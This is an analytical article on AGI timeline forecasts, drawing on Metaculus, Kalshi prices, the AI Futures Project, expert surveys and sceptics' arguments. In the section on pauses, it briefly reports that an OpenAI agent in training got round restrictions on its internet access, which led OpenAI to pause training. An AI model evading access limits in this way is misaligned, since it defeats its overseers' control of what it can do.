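In the most recent Metaculus listing, dated 26 October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI is 3 September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The middle half of the probability falls between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median for the first general AI system is 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

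The table shows how the two medians reached these values.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Question not yet open |
| Around 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
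| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In the first and largest change, the median for the weaker question fell by about 25 years from its early 2020 level, according to The Decoder. Most of the drop came in 2022 and 2023, as large language models improved quickly and ChatGPT made them famous. At one point the median was 18 October 2025, but that date has passed and the question is still open.

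Since then the medians have moved in both directions. One undated reading of the weaker question gives a median of October 2027 from 1,523 forecasters. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives a median of December 2026 from 1,554 forecasters. The second reading is probably the later one, since forecaster counts generally grow, and in that case the median date had moved ten months closer. By October 2025 the median was October 2027 again.

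The harder question followed a similar path. Its median was November 2031 when it had 1,421 forecasters. By February 2025, with 1,499, the median was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By that October it had moved back about three years, to June 2033. It then moved forward again by more than two and a half years, so the apparent trend depends on the starting date.

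From October 2025 to June 2026, the weaker question's median date moved eight months later, so it stayed almost exactly two years away. Only the latest reading breaks that pattern, with a median less than a year away.

That latest median, September 2027, also appears under a July 2026 date, which is probably a mistake, as October fits much better. A different July listing gives August 2028, close to the June 2028 median that Metaculus showed on 20 June. The September 2027 version also has 65 more comments than the June one, while the question had gained only 52 in the preceding eight months.

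If so, both medians moved earlier by one to two years between July and October, a period that includes the release of GPT-6 Astra. The release may well have caused the change, but we can't tell from the medians alone. Oddly, the range for weakly general AI begins a month before the date of the reading, so a quarter of the probability is on dates already past. Some forecasters may think an existing system will turn out to qualify, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

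A third Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will follow. In October the median was 28 months, down from about 33 a year earlier. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the "general AI system", which is supposed to be less capable than a superintelligence. Adding medians is only a rough guide, and just 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. But the order makes some sense, because only the general AI question requires a robot to build a model car.

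Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question's criteria. In April 2026 it gave an expected year of 2036, several years later than Metaculus's median at the time, but it had only 23 traders. An expected year is also an average, so a small chance of a date near 2100 makes it later but barely affects a median.

### Turning contract prices into a chance for 2027

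A contract that pays on an announcement "before January 2028" covers 2026 as well as 2027. A reader who wants the probability for 2027 alone also needs a contract from the same series that ends a year earlier.

In April 2026, Kalshi's headline prices implied about a 17% chance that any company would announce AGI before January 2027 and a 48% chance before January 2028, if read as probabilities. The chance that the first announcement would come during 2027 was therefore 31% (48 − 17). If 2026 ends without an announcement, that chance rises to 37%, which is the 31% divided by the 83% chance of no announcement before 2027.

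In general, if *p* is the price for the earlier date and *q* the price for the later one, the chance of an announcement between the two dates, given none before the first, is (*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*). The table shows the result for other pairs of prices.

| Series and date of prices | Earlier price | Later price | Chance in between, if none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company, April 2026 | 17% before 2027 | 48% before 2028 | 37% in 2027 |
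| Kalshi, OpenAI only, April 2026 | 15% before 2027 | 26% before 2028 | 13% in 2027 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI only, April 2026 | 26% before 2028 | 44% before 2030 | 24% in 2028 and 2029 together |
| Kalshi, any company, June 2026 | 64% before 2029 | 71% before 2030 | 19% in 2029 |
| Kalshi, any company, June 2026 | 71% before 2030 | 73% before 2031 | 7% in 2030 |

For OpenAI, 24% over two years is about 13% a year, so those prices imply a steady risk from 2027 to 2029. Before 2027, the prices for any company are only two points above those for OpenAI, so traders seemed to think that almost any early announcement would come from OpenAI. For 2027 itself, the gap is 20 points. Traders may have expected rivals to start claiming AGI that year, but it is hard to see why they would all wait until January.

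Some prices are inconsistent even within a single series. On 28 March, PredictMarketCap listed an announcement before April 2028 at 51% and one before July 2028 at 48%. The July price should be at least as high, because any announcement before April is also before July. A trader who could buy "Yes" for July at 48 cents and "No" for April at 49 cents would pay 97 cents and receive at least $1 whatever happened. Fees or a lack of willing sellers might make that trade impossible, but the example shows that headline prices can be off by a few points. If each April price in the 37% calculation were off by two points, in opposite directions, the result could be as low as 33% or as high as 41%.

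April's 37% is also out of date, and a planner should recalculate it from two live Kalshi prices taken on the same day. The calculation makes little difference this late in the year. If the contract for 2026 had fallen to 2% and the one ending in January 2028 stood at 40%, the chance of an announcement in 2027, given none in 2026, would be 38 ÷ 98, or 39%. Once 2026 ends without an announcement, the second contract's price gives the chance for 2027 directly.

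Kalshi's prices give only the probability of an announcement, so a planner has to estimate two more numbers to get the probability of AGI. Suppose the planner accepts the 37% chance of an announcement, thinks an announcement would have a 40% chance of being true by their own definition of AGI, and sees a 5% chance that AGI exists in 2027 if nobody announces it. The chance of AGI is then 0.37 × 0.4 + 0.63 × 0.05, or about 18%.

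## Independent forecasters who expect AGI after 2027

The AI Futures Project made 2027 famous as a date for AGI, though its authors thought AGI would more likely arrive later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains AI agents to speed up its research. The agents automate coding by about the start of 2027, and progress then accelerates until superintelligence arrives at the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

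When the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2027, but his median was 2028 and his co-author Lifland's was 2031 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). By AGI, both mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Amodei's "powerful AI" and much more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI.

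### From time horizons to faster research

The group forecasts AGI with a computer model, which it updated substantially in December 2025. The model first estimates when the automated coder will arrive and then how much faster research will go.

For the first step, the group originally extrapolated METR's time horizons for coding tasks. The result depends on how fast the horizon doubles and how long a horizon an automated coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one.

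In May 2026 METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. An automated coder with a horizon of a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would require just over nine more doublings. At four months per doubling, it would arrive in roughly mid-2029. Kokotajlo's April median was mid-2028, about a year sooner, probably because his group's model allows doublings to get faster as AI starts to help with research.

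The group now relies less on this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Since August they have given the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. If that amount doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

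*d* × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part of the uplift above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with the starting uplift if we count from August 2026 and keep his other two estimates.

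| Uplift now | Where the number comes from | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

Nobody has measured the starting value well. METR thinks its own figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might forbid them from using it. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much their company's product helps them.

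The group also extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate forecasters would be.

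In the second step, automated coders speed up the work of improving AI software. Later systems also get better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and each improvement helps produce the next. In August the group added to the model the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods, which slowed this acceleration somewhat. The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would make the acceleration faster.

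### How the medians moved

Both men's medians for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, as the table shows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

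The April 2026 dates are derived from the group's statement that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half. For the automated coder alone, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In 2025, Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and Lifland moved his date after the group corrected its first model. In 2026, they responded to faster growth in METR's time horizons and the success of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

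The August forecasts were only slightly earlier, but the group now assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. A planner who thinks governments or companies might hold AI back should therefore expect later dates than the group gives. The title of the November post mentioned earlier suggests that the group's dates have since moved closer to the original scenario.

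The ranges around these medians are also wide. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He gave 80% by January 2035, leaving a one-in-five chance that even this narrower milestone takes more than eight years. Lifland also adds time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. In April 2025, his median for a slightly stronger coding milestone was 2030, compared with the model's December 2028, and he now thinks his own date looks more accurate.

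Other researchers who expect rapid progress have also doubted the earliest dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts AI that might roughly double the speed of research engineering by early 2027, but still expects Anthropic's prediction to have been clearly proved wrong by the middle of that year.

### Reality against the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the specific predictions in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They found in February that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

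The result depends on how the graders combine the measures. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, so the authors preferred averaging across categories. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace their model implied.

In August the group put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. In the scenario, coding is automated roughly 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace it would take 28 months, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027. At 65% it would come in late 2027, although in February the group moved that date to mid-2028 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

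The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up, because the group also removed older predictions from the August comparison. Some of the scenario's political predictions had also failed. The scenario has China consolidating its AI projects and putting far more effort into acquiring chips by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

### What "AGI in 2034" referred to

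Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared and December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of less than three years. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrongly reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January.

The date 2034 referred to a different milestone, superintelligence, in the body of Voss's article and in earlier reports from TechCentral.ie and eWeek (*How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*). It probably wasn't Kokotajlo's date even for superintelligence. In their January post, Lifland and colleagues complain that newspapers attributed the forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, when it used Lifland's settings. They don't mention 2034, but that forecast is the most likely source of the date.

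By October the story was also nine months old, and Kokotajlo had since moved his dates earlier. Anyone who read the headline as current news would have been wrong about which milestone the forecast concerned, whose forecast it was and which way it had moved.

### Expert panels and surveys

Much later dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do both of the following:

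- outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- run at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

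The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is an overstatement. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The panel's definition of AGI explains some of the gap between its forecast and the AI Futures Project's, but probably not most of it. Under that definition, AGI has to be on sale at a reasonable price, and a majority of panelists have to recognise it. But Kokotajlo expects AGI about two decades earlier than the panel does, even though his definition requires at least as much ability, since the AI must match top experts and not just the 90th percentile.

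The panel is far from unanimous. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was that AI would be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

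Asking what a panel will agree on can also confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after critics found an error involving a question framed this way, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed many more AI researchers about two milestones. Its 2023 survey produced the 69-year gap between high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation of labour (2116). Sarma and colleagues attribute that gap partly to deployment, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. The questions differed mainly in that the first was about tasks and the second about occupations. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, so much of the gap is probably a framing effect.

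The survey's medians are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The combined forecast in 2023 also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, which a planner looking only at the median would miss.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubt that better AI will change the economy quickly, while others doubt that current methods can lead to AGI at all.

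In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to test it, retrain staff, change how they work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. More capable AI doesn't remove those steps, and dangerous uses call for more caution. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity, and they don't think reaching AGI would suddenly change everything.

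Slow adoption is a strong argument against expecting mass unemployment in 2027. It is a weaker argument against the AI Futures Project's scenario, because an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI also needs experience from real use to improve, so slow adoption would eventually slow research too.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that large language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching AGI. They learn mostly from text, while people and animals learn how the physical world behaves by watching and acting in it. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as the largest models get from text. He wants AI systems to learn "world models", which predict the consequences of actions, and to plan with them.

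LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces an answer one piece at a time. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a task of 1,000 steps would succeed 37% of the time. But models can now notice and correct many of their mistakes, so errors don't have to accumulate this way. Growing time horizons are stronger evidence against this argument than against his doubts about models' physical understanding.

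Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models are unreliable because they still make things up and fail to check claims against information they should have, and that larger models won't fix this. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Voss reports that Marcus also points to GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. The score set a record in September 2026 but stayed on the existing trend. That counts against claims of a sudden leap, but Amodei's forecast also assumes a steady trend, so the score doesn't show which date is right.

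Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that agents couldn't learn continuously from experience, use computers well enough or work properly with images and sound. He had learned from working on self-driving cars that going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90%, and that each further "nine" takes as much again. A convincing demonstration may therefore come many years before a product that people can trust.

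Karpathy expects researchers to solve these problems, so he disagrees with the labs mostly about how long that will take. In January 2026 he also reported that agents were doing about 80% of his programming in December, whereas he had done most of it by hand in November. This shows how quickly one weakness can shrink, though it is consistent with his ten-year estimate.

Many researchers share the doubts about current methods. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Voss also cites, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only current approaches, so a respondent could have given that answer and still expected new methods to produce AGI soon.

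### How their short-range forecasts turned out

Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on difficult tests. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Forecasters also appear to be underestimating how fast time horizons are growing, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

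In the spring 2026 survey, the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published its result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed, so AI had almost reached both forecasts with more than seven months left in the year.

The median expert also expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028. Starting from the May result, the 2030 date implies a doubling time of more than two and a half years. At Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, AI would get there by about October 2026. The institute has concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. That is a good reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate, though it doesn't show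 how many years too late.

Forecasters who expect AGI early have done better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 volunteers with the results at the end of 2025. Half of the volunteers expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts median for a similarly worded milestone.

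| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; the human baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

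Even this optimistic group forecast only about half the actual revenue. The higher revenue is some evidence against the view that AI is improving on tests without becoming useful, though customers can spend heavily on AI long before it raises productivity across the economy.

Volunteers who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it sooner. The two groups may have agreed about that year's scores but disagreed about what high scores would mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over whether doing well on benchmarks brings AI close to doing real jobs.

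## How close the systems of 2026 come to the definitions of AGI

Forecasters give different dates for AGI partly because they define it differently and partly because they disagree about AI itself. One way to separate these causes is to compare the best systems of late 2026 with several definitions and see how much the results differ.

Of the four definitions compared here, current systems come closest to Legg's minimal AGI. They fall clearly short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and of Amodei's powerful AI. Metaculus's tests are harder to judge, partly because some are awkward to run.

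### Metaculus's tests

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, claimed that AI had passed three of Metaculus's four tests for weakly general AI, leaving only the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, but Metaculus requires a single system to pass all four. A newer model could probably match all three results, though Mollick's examples don't show that one has.

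The Turing test is the most disputed of the three. In March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real people to be human, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*. But Metaculus refers to the silver award of the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous" in March 2025. Its administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, so somebody has to decide whether the GPT-4.5 experiment was tough enough.

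| Test for weakly general AI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turing test at Loebner silver level | Disputed, with no contest left to settle it |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Probably met |
| SAT mathematics | Score probably met, but the limit on training data is hard to prove |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | No accepted demonstration |
| All four in one system | Not shown |

The harder Metaculus question also requires a robot to build a model car, which has many small parts. The closest evidence in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's summary of his annual review of AI, is S1, a model from the robotics company Skild. S1 performed unfamiliar tasks after seeing video demonstrations and scored 66% on the company's own measure of step-by-step success. A version that received its instructions in words scored 9%, which may be the more relevant figure because Metaculus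 specifies human-readable instructions.

Metaculus can resolve the harder question even if nobody has run every test, provided that a developer makes a confident, credible statement that an existing system could pass, or that a majority of a panel made up of the question's author and two AI experts agrees that it could. The official date would then be the day the developer first described the system publicly, which could be months before anyone agreed that it qualified.

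### The Forecasting Research Institute's definition

The institute's definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. AI has reached a comparable level in a few kinds of work, including forecasting. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites an analysis by the institute suggesting that AI now matches superforecasters on a changing set of questions. But the best forecasting systems are built only for forecasting, often by combining models from several companies, so their success is little evidence that one could also do the work of a lawyer or an architect.

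METR's time horizons give a broader picture, though mostly of software work. Anthropic's Mythos preview had a horizon of about three hours at 80% success. At 50% success, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours. METR has too few long tasks to find the length at which the strongest models start to fail half the time, so it treats any result above 16 hours as unreliable. The test no longer shows how far ahead the best models are, but three hours at 80% success still looks short for jobs made up of projects that take months.

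Economic data provide another check, because employers would have strong reasons to use a system that met the institute's definition if one were on sale, even though the definition doesn't require AI to have changed the economy. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In software, according to a September article from MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Human review is one likely reason. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an *Ars Technica* report on a study in which checking the code became the bottleneck.

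These figures count against any claim that AI already meets an economic definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do, because companies would also show small gains if they had capable AI but were slow to reorganise around it.

### Legg's minimal AGI

Some researchers think AI has already passed the level of a typical person. In early 2026 a group that included philosophers, linguists and machine learning researchers argued in *Nature* that current systems have general intelligence. They noted that people make mistakes and have large gaps in their knowledge, and that a definition requiring expertise in every field would exclude Einstein. They also argued that a system doesn't need its own goals to be intelligent, so one that only answers questions could qualify (EuroZprávy.cz).

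The first argument applies well to minimal AGI, since Legg sets the bar at what most people can do. The second doesn't, because Legg has an agent in mind. An office worker is expected to notice what needs doing, ask for missing information and remember what happened last month.

The ARC-AGI-3 test measures part of this ability with game-like puzzles that players have to work out as they play. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the top models scored below 1%. The AI researcher François Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*).

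The improvement came within six months. On the same day in September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. The lower score is better for comparing models because the standard set-up doesn't favour any developer. The higher score shows what Astra can do with suitable tools.

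Tools affect other tests too. Benaich describes a study in which researchers changed the tools, context and feedback available to the model GLM-5.1, but not the model itself. Its success rate on 100 software bugs rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. A forecaster who expects better tools to fix most of today's failures will therefore think minimal AGI is closer than someone who judges the model alone.

Even the 99.9% score doesn't show that Astra can do everything a typical person can. Solving a new puzzle is different from getting better at a job over several months, an ability that Hassabis and Karpathy both regard as missing. Minimal AGI probably hasn't arrived if the definition includes learning on the job, but the case that it has is fairly strong if the definition leaves that out.

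### Amodei's powerful AI

Powerful AI has to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. In May, Mythos had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours. Task length would have to double 4.7 more times to reach two working weeks, or about 80 hours. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months, AI would get there around the end of 2027, which fits Amodei's forecast. At METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2029.

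This calculation covers only one part of his definition, and only for software. Powerful AI also has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which also grades older predictions, gave only partial credit to a forecast that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but researchers didn't broadly agree that these discoveries were significant.

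AI also struggles with some long creative work. One task in *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on a set of concrete tasks, is to make an original text adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least ten hours of play as good as an acclaimed existing game. Two leading models both rated this as something AI clearly hadn't done yet. Present systems are much further from powerful AI than from minimal AGI.

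### How much of the gap is definition

These comparisons suggest that definitions can easily account for a difference of several years between forecasts. Someone could consistently think that minimal AGI has nearly arrived and that powerful AI is five years away. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

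Forecasts about clearly defined events show this disagreement more directly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, which leaves little room to argue about what the question means. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance, but Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

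Forecasts of AGI also differ when forecasters share a definition. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition and gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus's own median for the harder question, which uses the same definition, is now 2030. Much of that gap may be due to timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out.

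FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, tries to avoid the problem by comparing researchers who define AGI in roughly the same way, as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It includes only those who have published at least two precise forecasts with ranges, so readers can also see how each person's view has changed. This excludes most of the famous people in AI, who rarely give precise forecasts or update them.

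Much of the remaining disagreement concerns whether AI will speed up its own development.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Benaich notes that researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed, so the figure needs an outside check.

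Like Claude's share of Anthropic's code, this figure doesn't measure speed. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another. A project would then take 74% as long, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work, which is also when Sarma and colleagues would revise longer timelines. The real speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people have to check what Claude does. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

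OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and *Help Net Security* reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The system is useful but still far from an automated researcher.

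The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argued that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks. If AI were already improving itself quickly, results on those tasks should be among the first to rise.

The AI Futures Project, which expects rapid progress, now believes its scenario overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. The group's estimate for late 2025 is about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year. It says the help grew significantly during 2025, but that nobody can measure its level well.

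Karpathy's autoresearch program is one small example of the full loop. It lets an agent edit the code that trains a model, run five-minute experiments and keep the changes that work, all night on a single chip. But short experiments are the easiest part of research to automate because the results come back quickly. Benaich writes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement of this kind without people, and that agents still need to learn which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an approach.

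The evidence so far supports a moderate speed-up. It doesn't rule out a much larger one in 2027, since Claude's share of the work grew so fast in six months. But a forecaster who relies on that growth has to assume that Claude will take on the harder parts of research as it did the easier ones.

### What pauses do to the dates

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, whereas the AI Futures Project's full-speed forecasts assume no such slowdowns. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, it paused all other training and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

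A pause of a few weeks at one company hardly changes a forecast that covers several years, particularly if rival companies keep working. Shelving a release has even less effect on when AGI first exists in a laboratory, though it delays when customers can use it.

A longer slowdown across the industry would lower the chance of AGI by a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2028 at full speed, and a one-in-three chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. If the two are independent, the overall chance falls to 20%. In practice they are linked, because companies are most likely to slow down when their models become alarming. The chance of a slowdown is therefore probably highest in the cases where AGI would otherwise come soonest.

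The leaders' calls to slow down do not alone justify a large adjustment. The Hong Kong article *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, published by etnet, argues that these calls will remain moral appeals as long as nobody can verify or enforce a common limit. That could change if governments adopted the legal speed limits Amodei has proposed.

### A forecast that nobody can grade

On 8 October 2026 the State of AI Report published nine predictions for the following year. The last one reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

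This is odd because the State of AI Report (2026) is unusually careful about its predictions. It promises that each one has a named event, a threshold and a deadline. It grades its own predictions a year later, but it publishes the grades and the reasons for them. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

The prediction "AGI 2027" doesn't specify a threshold for AGI, and its deadline is unclear. If the publication grades it in October 2027, it will have to decide how to treat the remaining months of the year. It could grade the prediction as correct because of a claim like Jensen Huang's, or as incorrect because AI still can't do most jobs, and the wording would allow either verdict. The publication's good record is on specific predictions, so it doesn't help in judging this one.

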